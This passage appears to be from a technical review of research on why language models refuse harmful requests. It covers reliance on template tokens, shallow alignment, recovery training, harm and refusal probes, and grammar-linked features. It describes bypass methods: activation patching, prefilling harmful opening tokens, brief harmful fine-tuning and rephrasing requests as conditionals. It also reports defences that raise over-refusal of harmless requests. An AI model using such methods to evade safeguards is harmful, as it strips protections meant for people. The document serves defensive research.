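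Patching the template region in only a few important heads had a large effect, while patching the message had little. In most of the models, the effect of patching the message remained much smaller even as the number of patched heads grew.

The user's words still matter. The markers are identical for every request, so any information about harm in their values must have come from the message. When the researchers patched the message, they left the markers' values unchanged, so that information was still there. The experiment therefore shows that information about harm mostly reaches the last position through the markers, not directly from the words.

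The score is a stand-in for a real refusal, so Leong and colleagues also let the models write full replies. This time they replaced values in the template region throughout the reply and left the request unchanged. The models then complied with far more of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another standard test set. The compliance rates matched or exceeded those of three established attacks, and the difference was especially clear on the two Llama 3 models, which resisted those attacks better. The method requires access to the model's internal values, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

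This is the most direct evidence that refusals depend on template tokens. It would be stronger if Leong and colleagues had also replaced the values at the message's own positions during the reply. They instead compared their intervention with attacks that change the prompt, so we can't tell from the full replies how much more the template region matters than the message. They also caution that other safety-trained models may not have the same weakness.

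Adding a marker can have the opposite effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful replies partway through by inserting the markers that open the assistant's turn, and models started refusing again. The vectors at the inserted markers also separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than those at the last token the model had written. The markers contain no information about the request, so they presumably work by collecting information already in the text, though their position in the reply may also matter.

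The tendency to refuse can also weaken at the template tokens. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track this tendency in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the probe's score dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, where the template markers are. In safer models, the score dropped little or not at all, and in some it rose. The drop alone doesn't show that the markers caused the harmful answers.

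### Checking for harm during the reply

If refusals depend too much on the markers before a reply, a model might be safer if the check continued while it wrote. Leong and colleagues tried to separate the decision from the template region in this way. They took a direction for harmfulness, d, from the vectors at a template marker and found that in the middle layers it could also identify harmful content in the first 50 tokens of a reply. They then applied a rule at each new position:

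if x · d > λ, replace x with x + αd; otherwise leave x alone.

Here λ is the threshold for intervening and α sets the strength of the intervention. When the text looks harmful, the rule strengthens the signal for harm, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

With the rule in place, the success rates of three attacks on Gemma 2 9B fell from 89.3% to 0.0%, from 62.3% to 5.7%, and from 94.3% to 11.9%. On Llama 3 8B, one of the attacks had never worked, and the success rates of the other two fell from 29.6% to 3.1% and from 56.6% to 16.2%.

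These reductions are large but weak evidence that dependence on the template region caused the failures, because adding a direction that promotes refusal would probably stop many attacks whatever their cause. The comparison also covers only attacks. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding a similar direction, so a fair test should also measure over-refusal. Leong and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept because it doesn't change the model's parameters, and so doesn't change what the model learned to rely on.

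### Does a full stop itself carry the refusal signal?

In 2024, researchers reported that a single character at the end of a prompt could alter whether a model refused. In 2025, the security team Unit 42 reported that punctuation can affect whether a model's safeguards take effect, according to heise's *Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely*. Both findings would make sense if punctuation carried a refusal signal, but also if changes to a message altered what the template markers collect from it.

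None of the experiments described here shows that a full stop carries the signal. Tigges and colleagues changed the vectors at punctuation marks but studied sentiment, while Leong and colleagues studied refusal but changed the vectors at template markers. A full stop could plausibly pass information about harm to the markers, but the Gemma results are a reason for caution. The Gemma model in the logic test hardly used its full stops, while the Gemma models in the template study depended heavily on their markers.

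The usual test sets make the question harder to answer. Arditi and colleagues show an example harmful request from JailbreakBench without a closing full stop and an example harmless one from Alpaca with one. Leong and colleagues drew on the same two sources. If this pattern is common in both datasets, some of the measured difference between harmful and harmless requests could come from punctuation. Punctuation can't explain the whole difference, since changing these vectors also changes whether models refuse, but an experiment on full stops would have to rule out that it explains part of it.

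Such an experiment could use pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same length and punctuation. Researchers would copy only the full stop's vector from the harmless request into the harmful one, let the template markers update, and check whether the model still refuses. Copying the vector at an ordinary word instead would show whether the full stop has more effect than an ordinary word. They would also need to copy the full stop's vector from the harmful request into the harmless one to see whether it alone can cause a needless refusal.

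## Why do refusals depend on the first few words of the reply?

The reply begins right after the template markers, and in many chat models its first few words largely determine the rest. A reply that opens with "I cannot" nearly always continues as a refusal. But if the reply starts as an answer, the model often goes on to give the harmful information. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this pattern shallow safety alignment. Alignment is shallow if safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities mainly at the first few positions of the reply. At later positions, the probabilities stay close to those of the base model, the pretrained model that the training started from.

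### Measuring how deep the training goes

Qi and colleagues measured depth by comparing the aligned model with its base model at each position k of a reply y:

D_k = KL( p_aligned(· | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) ).

The experiment used 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer. For the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, D_k was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The text before each position is part of a harmful answer, so a low D_k late in the reply means the chat model would continue that answer much as the base model would.

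An extreme case makes the problem clear. The probability of a harmful answer h is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero by making its first token impossible, even if the probability of the rest given that token stays at 1. The model would then pass every ordinary safety test, but it would write the whole harmful answer if anything else supplied the first token.

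The real chat models' refusals depended largely on how the reply began. Llama 2 7B Chat answered almost none of the harmful instructions under normal conditions, but it answered 42.1% when its reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when it began with the first forty. A refusal opening had the opposite effect on the base models. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its replies started with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed on normal tests just by teaching the model to start with a refusal.

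Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once its reply has begun harmfully. The example refusals that people write refuse from the start, so they don't show the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

Further training also undoes safety most easily at the first tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities changed most at the start of the reply. They then repeated the full fine-tuning with a penalty that limited changes much more strongly at the first five positions than at later ones. The final rate of harmful replies was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is better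 evidence than the divergence alone because the experiment intervened on the early tokens.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, cautions that such findings hold for selected models and settings and do not prove that post-training changes only a model's style.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Suppose a base model is learning the refusal "I cannot help with that", with the invented probabilities below. The loss for a token with probability p is −log p, and training pushes up that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) with strength 1 − p.

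| Token | Probability p | Loss | Push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| cannot | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| help | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The first two tokens account for 89% of the total loss. After "I cannot help", the base model already gives "with" a high probability, so training on that token changes the model very little.

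Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this idea into a theorem. By autoregressive consistency they mean a model's tendency to continue text in the way it has begun. Their proof runs as follows:

1. Assume that, for any small ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. This must hold for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data.
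2. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly change the probabilities. With only two possible tokens, for example, the rate of change is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99.
3. Assume that changes in the model's parameters can change the scores at a rate of at most C. The probabilities at late positions then change at a rate below C√(2ε).
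4. Each late token therefore contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to adjust the parameters. Early tokens dominate, both in supervised fine-tuning and in direct preference optimization.
5. One update barely changes the late probabilities, so the assumption still holds at the next update with a slightly larger ε. If the learning rate is small enough, the late probabilities remain close to the base model's throughout a fixed number of updates.

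The first assumption is much stronger than the data support. Lyu and colleagues measured how well two Llama base models predicted 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, not near 1. They call this a soft version of their assumption. With ε = 0.5, the limit in step 3 is C, which is no lower than it would be without the assumption. The argument could still apply to many individual tokens, since an average of 0.5 can combine near-certain tokens with a few that are hard to predict.

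The theorem also bounds change only at late positions, and Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the early ones. The theorem requires a learning rate that depends on how little the late probabilities may change, so it might not cover a longer or more forceful training run.

An earlier explanation, from November 2025, also starts from gradients. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, define the gradient size at position t as

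G(t) = ‖ ∂ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) / ∂θ ‖,

where θ stands for the model's parameters. They argue that G(t) shrinks later in the reply for two reasons. Later tokens depend on more context, which dilutes the signal as it passes through attention, and early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a signal from many terms of the loss.

Neither reason is conclusive. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so the early positions have no parameters of their own. Attention also connects each token directly to all earlier ones, so later tokens need not have a longer path through the network.

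Bach and colleagues support their account with divergences and token counts, not measured gradients. In Llama 3.1 8B, the aligned model's divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 later. They also counted "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, and treated them as signs of incomplete training. But probabilities must add up to 1, so such tokens exist wherever the two models differ, even where safety training has worked. In harmful contexts the count fell from about 45 early in the reply to about 35 later, although by their account training is least complete later in the reply. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

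In both accounts, early tokens receive most of the training signal, so later predictions stay close to the base model's. Lyu and colleagues attribute the weak signal from late tokens to their predictability, while Bach and colleagues attribute it to their position. A surprising token late in a reply would distinguish the two explanations, since it should produce a strong signal if predictability is the cause and a weak one if position is.

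### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues' remedy supplies exactly such tokens. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time, the model learned to give the refusal straight away. The other half, the reply began with the first k tokens of the harmful answer, where k was a random number from 1 to 100, and the model learned to switch to the refusal. The loss was

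L = −0.2 · E[log p(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] − 0.8 · E[log p(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over examples. The second term covers ordinary requests x′ with the model's own earlier replies y′, to keep its normal behaviour from changing.

If a reply already contains 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the model might give "I" a probability of only 0.001 as the next token. The loss on "I" would then be 6.9, more than twice the largest loss in the table above, even though the token is at position 21.

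The training raised the divergence from the base model at later positions and reduced harmful replies in every test:

| Condition | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens** | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| **Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens** | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| **Automatically optimized text added to the request** | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| **Varied sampling settings** | 54.9% | 11.3% |

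This training worked far into the reply with very few examples, which favours the explanation based on predictability. If late positions received only a weak signal regardless of the token, the training should have been harder.

Ordinary usefulness fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares replies to general instructions with those of an older model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But few general instructions look harmful, so over-refusal could still have increased.

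Recovery also depends on where the harmful text appears. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to recover from harmful openings, then tested it with 25-token harmful passages. The model went on to write harmful text in 3.8% of cases when the passage opened the reply, but in 18.4% when it interrupted a refusal. Even a long refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing.

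They then trained the model on interruptions instead. For each example, they tried 32 positions in a refusal and chose the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful passage. This cut the rate for interruptions to 2.7%, but the rate for harmful openings was 6.5%, slightly worse than after the first kind of training. The trade-off was clearer on Gemma 2 9B, where training on interruptions instead of openings lowered the rate for interruptions from 13.2% to 0.3% but raised the rate for openings from 7.1% to 13.8%.

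### A deeper refusal can still depend on grammar

If refusals depend less on their opening words, they might also depend less on the grammar of the request. Klerings and colleagues tested this on a version of Gemma 2 9B that Qi's team had trained to recover. The model's rate of harmful answers was 25 percentage points higher for the worst grammatical form than for commands without that training, and still 19 points higher with it. The test used only 100 harmful requests, so the 6-point improvement could be partly due to chance.

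Depth and invariance concern different changes. A deep refusal holds when the start of the reply changes, while an invariant refusal holds when the form of the request changes. Two invented models have one property each:

| Chance of refusing a harmful request | Normal start to the reply | Harmful start to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep model, command** | 99% | 99% |
| **Deep model, conditional** | 40% | 40% |
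| **Invariant model, command** | 99% | 10% |
| **Invariant model, conditional** | 99% | 10% |

Recovery examples train a model to reduce the difference between the columns. Unlike the consistency training loss, their loss does not compare a command with a conditional.

Depth could still help indirectly by letting the model recover after it starts to answer. If a model starts to answer 1% of harmful commands and 30% of harmful conditionals, and recovers from 80% of those starts, the final rates would be 0.2% and 6%, and the gap would shrink from 29 points to about 6. Klerings and colleagues found a much smaller reduction, so the model may rarely have recovered in these cases. One possible but untested reason is that recovery examples start with openly harmful text, whereas a reply to a hypothetical question may start with harmless background and become harmful gradually.

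Klerings and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model so that harmful content produces incoherent internal values instead of ones that would lead to a harmful answer. If the model represented harm the same way whatever the grammar, the defence should work the same way for every form. In the Llama and Mistral models they tested, harmful commands reliably triggered the circuit breakers, but the other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals.

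An ordinary refusal is still safe, so this result is weaker evidence of danger than the 19-point gap, but it shows that grammar still affects how the model arrives at a safe reply. The models with circuit breakers also wrongly refused more of the harmless JBB-Behaviors requests. Klerings and colleagues conclude that shallow alignment and sensitivity to grammar are different problems that need separate solutions.

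### When a model writes before it answers

An ordinary chat model has no space to work through a request before it replies. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found that in a medical model, signs of a decision to refuse were largely absent while the model read a request, then appeared at the start of the answer. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, so the decision can come before the reply, either during the reasoning or at the boundary between the reasoning and the reply.

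*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examined when four open models decide whether to refuse. Each model received 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and produced five chains of thought per prompt, with five replies sampled from each chain. An automatic judge scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full harmful compliance. Fixing the chain greatly reduced the variation in scores in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation with a fixed chain was 0.003. If the models had decided before they began to reason, replies from different chains should have varied no more than replies from the same chain.

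They then chose prompts for which different chains led to opposite outcomes, and regenerated the rest of the text ten times after each sentence. GPT-OSS-20B settled on an outcome gradually. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, often settled on one in its first sentence.

Very similar first sentences could have opposite effects. For one harmful request, an opening that treated the question as the model's own problem gave an average score of 0.98 over 15 replies, while one that described someone asking the question gave 0.00. Both openings had similar effects in a Qwen model that had learned from the same DeepSeek model, perhaps because both models inherited the same associations from it. In these models, refusals depend on the opening words of the reasoning rather than those of the reply.

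GPT-OSS-20B might differ because its safety training taught it to reason about written policies, but it is also a larger model. These prompts were also selected because their outcomes varied. On other prompts, a model may reach the same decision whatever it writes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could sometimes predict a reasoning model's decision to use a tool before the model had written any reasoning. They did not study refusal, but their result is a reason not to assume that written reasoning always comes before the decision.

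A model's reasoning text and its internal values both affect whether it refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) changed the internal values of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to make it comply. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote a new chain under the altered values, 94% of refusals were reversed. When they restored the normal values but kept the new chain, about half of that effect remained, so the text alone can lead the model to comply.

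More reasoning doesn't always help a model refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that refusal scores drop just before the answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the scores dropped less and the models refused more often.

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the influence of early text instead of trying to reduce it. The model first writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the decision matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4%. In a variant with a different reward, removing the written decision did more damage than removing the assessment, which suggests that committing to a decision matters more than discussing the request. The model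 also refused more harmless requests, and its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4%.

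## Does the model still recognise harm when it fails to refuse?

Training a model to recover from a bad start only slightly reduced its sensitivity to grammar, so part of the problem probably arises earlier, while the model processes the request. If a model refuses a harmful command but answers the same request phrased as a conditional, the rewording may have weakened the internal signal that marks a request as harmful. Or the signal may be intact but fail to trigger a refusal.

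Both explanations predict the same replies. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that researchers can't use refusal rates to tell them apart, even though they call for opposite remedies. If the model's signal of harm is weak, the model needs more or better safety data, whereas an intact signal means that the link between the signal and the refusal needs repair. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out which remedy applies.

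### A probe trained only on commands

Klerings and colleagues looked for the signal with a centroid probe. At each layer l, they averaged the model's vectors over all token positions and subtracted the mean of the training requests, which gives h_l. The averages of h_l over the harmful and the harmless training requests are the centroids, μ_harmful and μ_harmless. A new request gets the score

s_l = cos(h_l, μ_harmful) − cos(h_l, μ_harmless),

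where cos is the cosine similarity. The probe averages the scores over all layers and classifies the request as harmful if the result is zero or more. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless training requests, subtracting the mean makes the two centroids exact opposites, so the score is just 2 cos(h_l, μ_harmful). The probe then amounts to a single direction at each layer.

Klerings and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of the JBB-Behaviors commands and tested it on the remaining 30% in all eight grammatical forms. It had therefore seen no version of the test requests and no form except the command. Its accuracy was around 70% on all eight forms, compared with 50% for guessing, while the rate of harmful answers varied widely between forms. The researchers conclude that the models still represent harm when the grammar changes, and that some other signal must cause the failures to refuse.

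### How much a stable 70% proves

The result does show that some difference between harmful and harmless requests remains when the grammar changes. All the training requests were commands, so the probe couldn't use grammar to tell harmful ones from harmless ones, and whatever it used instead worked equally well on questions and conditionals.

But the probe misclassifies three requests in ten, and the models' own refusals can be more accurate. Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands and answered 75 of the 100 harmless ones, an accuracy of 87.5%. If the probe is about 70% accurate on this model too, refusal must depend on information that the probe misses. That information could weaken in a conditional without affecting the probe. Averaging over all positions may be one reason for the probe's low accuracy, because it would dilute a signal concentrated at one or two tokens.

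The probe's accuracy can also stay the same when its classifications shift. Suppose it correctly classifies 24 of 30 harmful commands and 18 of 30 harmless ones, then 18 of 30 harmful conditionals and 24 of 30 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 70% both times, yet it classifies fewer conditionals as harmful, whether or not they are. Gemma 2 2B's refusals changed in the same way, since it refused fewer conditionals than commands among both harmful and harmless requests. Separate error rates for harmful and harmless requests would reveal such a shift.

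Probes can also succeed by using the wrong cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they caught only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful datasets. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so the probes had largely learned how people phrase harmful prompts.

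The centroid probe avoids this problem because its harmful and harmless examples have the same grammar and similar subjects. Its accuracy may be lower simply because the test is harder and fairer. The probe could still be relying on vocabulary, though. Wang and colleagues' probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which contain words such as "kill". Changing a prompt's grammar usually keeps such words, so a probe that relied on them would also be stable across the change.

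A probe's failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because a different probe might find it. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless requests with a single direction in 12 small models. These included base models and models whose ability to refuse had been removed, so a model can represent harm without refusing it.

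### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two signals at different positions. They compared the vectors at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template marker before the reply. At each position they computed one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell into:

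| Mistake | Last token of the instruction | Last template marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request answered** | Closer to the harmful requests | Closer to the answered requests |
| **Harmless request refused** | Closer to the harmless requests | Closer to the refused requests |

The vectors grouped by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal or compliance at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also examined neighbouring positions, but the vectors grouped by harm only at the last token of the instruction. They chose these positions after noticing that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template markers after the instruction were missing.

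To test whether the signals have different effects, they computed a harmfulness direction from the same kind of difference in averages as the refusal direction, but taken at the end of the instruction. The two directions are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from the refusals alone what each direction represents.

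Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed such answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them unchanged.

The result for the harmfulness direction is strong evidence because the same direction produced refusals in the ordinary task and an affirmative word in this one, so it can't just promote words of refusal. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence. "No" was already the right answer, and a direction that promotes words of refusal would also promote "No", so the model's judgment could have changed without affecting its answer. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may elicit words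 of refusal without making the model actually decide to decline.

Punctuation could also explain some of the clustering if the harmful instructions ended in a full stop less often than the harmless ones, because their last token would then more often be a word. But this would not easily explain why adding the direction makes the model treat a request about a cake as harmful.

### When the signal for harm survives

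Other experiments have found both kinds of failure. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 of a model but still received a harmful answer, so at least those failures occurred after the model had detected the harm.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three types of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B. One type left the harm signal in place but weakened the refusal signal. Another weakened both. The third type, which reworded requests the most naturally, weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, so a measurable refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. With this third type, the harm signal came back strongly during the first 32 tokens of the reply, when the model had already started to answer.

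The separation between the harm and refusal directions also varies by layer. In the same model, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28, so a comparison at a middle layer could miss the later separation.

The signals for harm and refusal are connected even where they differ. Chu, Sun and Weng (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026) identified attention heads that respond when a single harmful word replaces a harmless one, and other heads that promote refusal during the reply. Disabling the harm-detecting heads weakened the output of the refusal heads, and they compared this with disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads. Since the paired prompts differ in only one word, the harm-detecting heads may detect dangerous vocabulary more than harmful intent.

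Refusal also seems to use only part of what a model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 7B, which cut the refusal rate from 25% to 0% but hardly changed the model's moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson also copied activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs and found that refusal in this model depends on a narrow signal for harm rather than the wider set of moral features behind its judgments. In a Llama model, the same kind of comparison found that refusal drew on broader moral content.

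None of these studies isolated the effect of grammar. Together with the stable probe, they make it more likely, but not certain, that the model still recognises the harm in a request phrased as a conditional. If it does, the form must affect the step from recognising harm to refusing.

### Searching for a feature that depends on grammar

Klerings and colleagues looked for that influence in Gemma 2 2B. They started with sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's vector x into a sum of simpler parts:

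x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength in the current text. Training keeps all but a few strengths at zero at any one time, so people can often describe what activates each feature. Pretrained autoencoders were available for this model, along with short feature descriptions written by a language model.

The next step was to rank the features by their effect on refusal. Let R be the refusal signal, the length of the layer-15 vector at the last position along the refusal direction. The gradient ∇R gives the change in an earlier vector that would raise R fastest. The score

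RGᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

is therefore the predicted rise in R for a small increase in feature i.

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) introduced this method in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* and tried it on three harmless requests that Gemma 2 2B answered. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, one of the top features concerned infectious disease. Strengthening that feature made the model refuse and mention a potentially dangerous pathogen. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal signal.

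Lee and colleagues had picked requests near the boundary between answering and refusing, because the gradient gives little information when R is already high. Klerings and colleagues used harmful conditionals that the model had failed to refuse and averaged the scores over them. They searched layers 1 to 5, where models typically process grammar.

They then compared each feature's average strength in commands and conditionals from separate collections of ordinary text, and kept the 50 highest-ranked features that were stronger in commands. Even a small difference was enough, so passing this filter doesn't by itself show that a feature is grammatical. The researchers made the final selection by hand, choosing features whose descriptions mentioned grammar, phrasing or commands.

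### Strengthening the imperative feature

They studied feature 3347 in layer 5 most closely. Its description refers to imperative verbs and expressions related to commands. They added the feature to the vectors at every token of the request, without changing the text, and let the model reply.

Gemma 2 2B had given harmful answers to 97 requests across the seven forms other than the command. With the feature strengthened, it refused all 97. The feature was found using conditionals, which made up 24 of these requests, so the effect carried over to the 73 in other forms. Three random features, added with the same settings, produced refusals in about 18% of cases on average.

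The feature also turned about 55% of the answers to harmless JBB-Behaviors requests into refusals, ranging from 49% to 66% depending on the form. Weakening the feature had much less effect, since only 8 of the 100 refused harmful commands then got a harmful answer.

Klerings and colleagues infer that refusal works like a "soft AND-gate". A strict gate would refuse only harmful commands, but in a soft one, a strong harm signal can partly make up for a weak command signal. Harmful requests have a strong harm signal, so adding the command signal always triggers refusal. The harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors merely resemble harmful ones, so adding it triggers refusal for only some of them. Everyday commands have too weak a harm signal to trigger refusal, and the larger models in the control test almost never refused them.

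### Addition or conjunction

The results rule out a strict gate, because Gemma 2 2B gave no harmful answer to 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals. For the same reason, Klerings and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the grammatical signal is necessary for refusal. A simple sum would explain the pattern without any special interaction between harm and form. Let H be the signal for harm and F the signal for a command, and suppose the model refuses when R = H + F is greater than 1. With invented values:

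| Request | H | F | R | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful command** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Refusal |
| **Harmful conditional** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| **Harmful conditional, feature strengthened** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Refusal |
| **Harmless but suspicious conditional, feature strengthened** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Refusal |
| **Less suspicious conditional, feature strengthened** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Answer |
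| **Everyday command** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Answer |

Here, any other push of 0.6 towards refusal would have the same effect as the command signal, even if it had nothing to do with grammar. All the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues tested behaved this way, and at high strengths the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests came close to 100%. The control test with everyday commands doesn't rule out a sum either, because the researchers didn't strengthen the feature in that test.

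If the signals add, strengthening the feature should raise R equally for harmful and harmless requests, but if harm multiplies the effect of form, R should rise more for the harmful ones. We can't tell these cases apart from the share of replies that change, because that share depends on how close each request was to the threshold.

The feature might also make a request look more harmful, as the disease feature apparently did in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and so raise H as well as F. Asking the model whether the altered request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, would help to check this.

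### How far the evidence reaches

The random baseline shows that merely disturbing the model causes some refusals, but far fewer than feature 3347 does. However, the comparison favours feature 3347, because the researchers selected it for its predicted effect on refusal and tuned its strength to raise R as much as possible. They did neither for the random features. A stricter baseline would use features with equally high scores but no connection to grammar. The reported 18% covers only harmful requests, so we can't tell from it how much of the 55% on harmless requests came from disturbance alone.

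Eight other features chosen in the same way also caused refusals, six of them for more than 90% of the harmful requests the model had answered. Two of the eight, whose descriptions mention phrases beginning with "how to", turned 96% and 91% of the harmful answers into refusals. Another, described as responding to queries and requests for information, turned 78% into refusals. These descriptions fit questions at least as well as commands. The features may all relate to the user wanting instructions, which is partly a matter of meaning. Klerings and colleagues treat the automatic descriptions as rough summaries.

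They repeated the search on two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and again found features described in terms of instructions:

| Model | Harmful answers turned into refusals | Harmless answers turned into refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 100% | 55% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 97% | 58% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 98% | 44% |

The effect is therefore not unique to Gemma 2 2B, although the comparison with random features was run only on that model. In Qwen, the search covered only four layers because autoencoders were not available for the others.

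## How does training data tie refusals to form?

If a model refuses harmful commands more readily than harmful questions, it most likely learned to do so from the examples that taught it to refuse. Suppose those examples include 100 harmful requests, all of them commands, and 100 harmless requests, of which 60 are commands and 40 are questions. At least two rules give the right reply every time:

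| Training requests | Right reply | "Refuse if harmful" | "Refuse if harmful and a command" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 harmful commands** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| **60 harmless commands** | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| **40 harmless questions** | Answer | Answer | Answer |

The two rules give different results only for harmful questions. The training data contains no harmful questions, so both rules have the same training loss, and the data can't determine which one the model learns.

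Adding harmful questions to the training data gives the two rules different losses. If a model follows either rule with 99% confidence and the right reply to a harmful question is a refusal, the loss on that question is −log 0.99, or 0.01, under the first rule and −log 0.01, or 4.6, under the second. With only 10 such questions added to the 100 commands, the average loss on harmful requests is 0.01 under the first rule and 0.43 under the second, so training favours the first.

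Refusals could still be tied to form in other ways. For example, a model that refuses harmful commands and questions but answers harmful requests phrased as conditionals would fit all the data. Without the harmless questions, a model could also fit the data by refusing every question.

### How form gains weight

A very simple model shows how training can give weight to form even when harm alone would be enough. Let

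P(refuse) = σ(aH + bC),

where H is 1 for a harmful request, C is 1 for a command, and both are otherwise 0. The weights a and b start at zero, so the model at first refuses everything with probability 0.5. In the first update, each example that calls for a refusal pushes up the weights of the features it has by 0.5, and each example that calls for an answer pushes them down by 0.5. For the 200 requests above, the total pushes are

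a: 100 × 0.5 = 50

b: 100 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.5 = 20.

The model is now more likely to refuse a request if it is a command. If 40 of the harmful commands were questions instead, the push on b would be 60 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.5 = 0. The push therefore depends on whether commands are more common among harmful requests than among harmless ones, not on how common they are overall.

With more training, the harmless commands would gradually reduce the share of the score that depends on form. But the training signal may become too weak before then. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that models first learn simple cues that fit the data. Once those cues have brought the loss close to zero, little signal is left to teach the model what requests mean.

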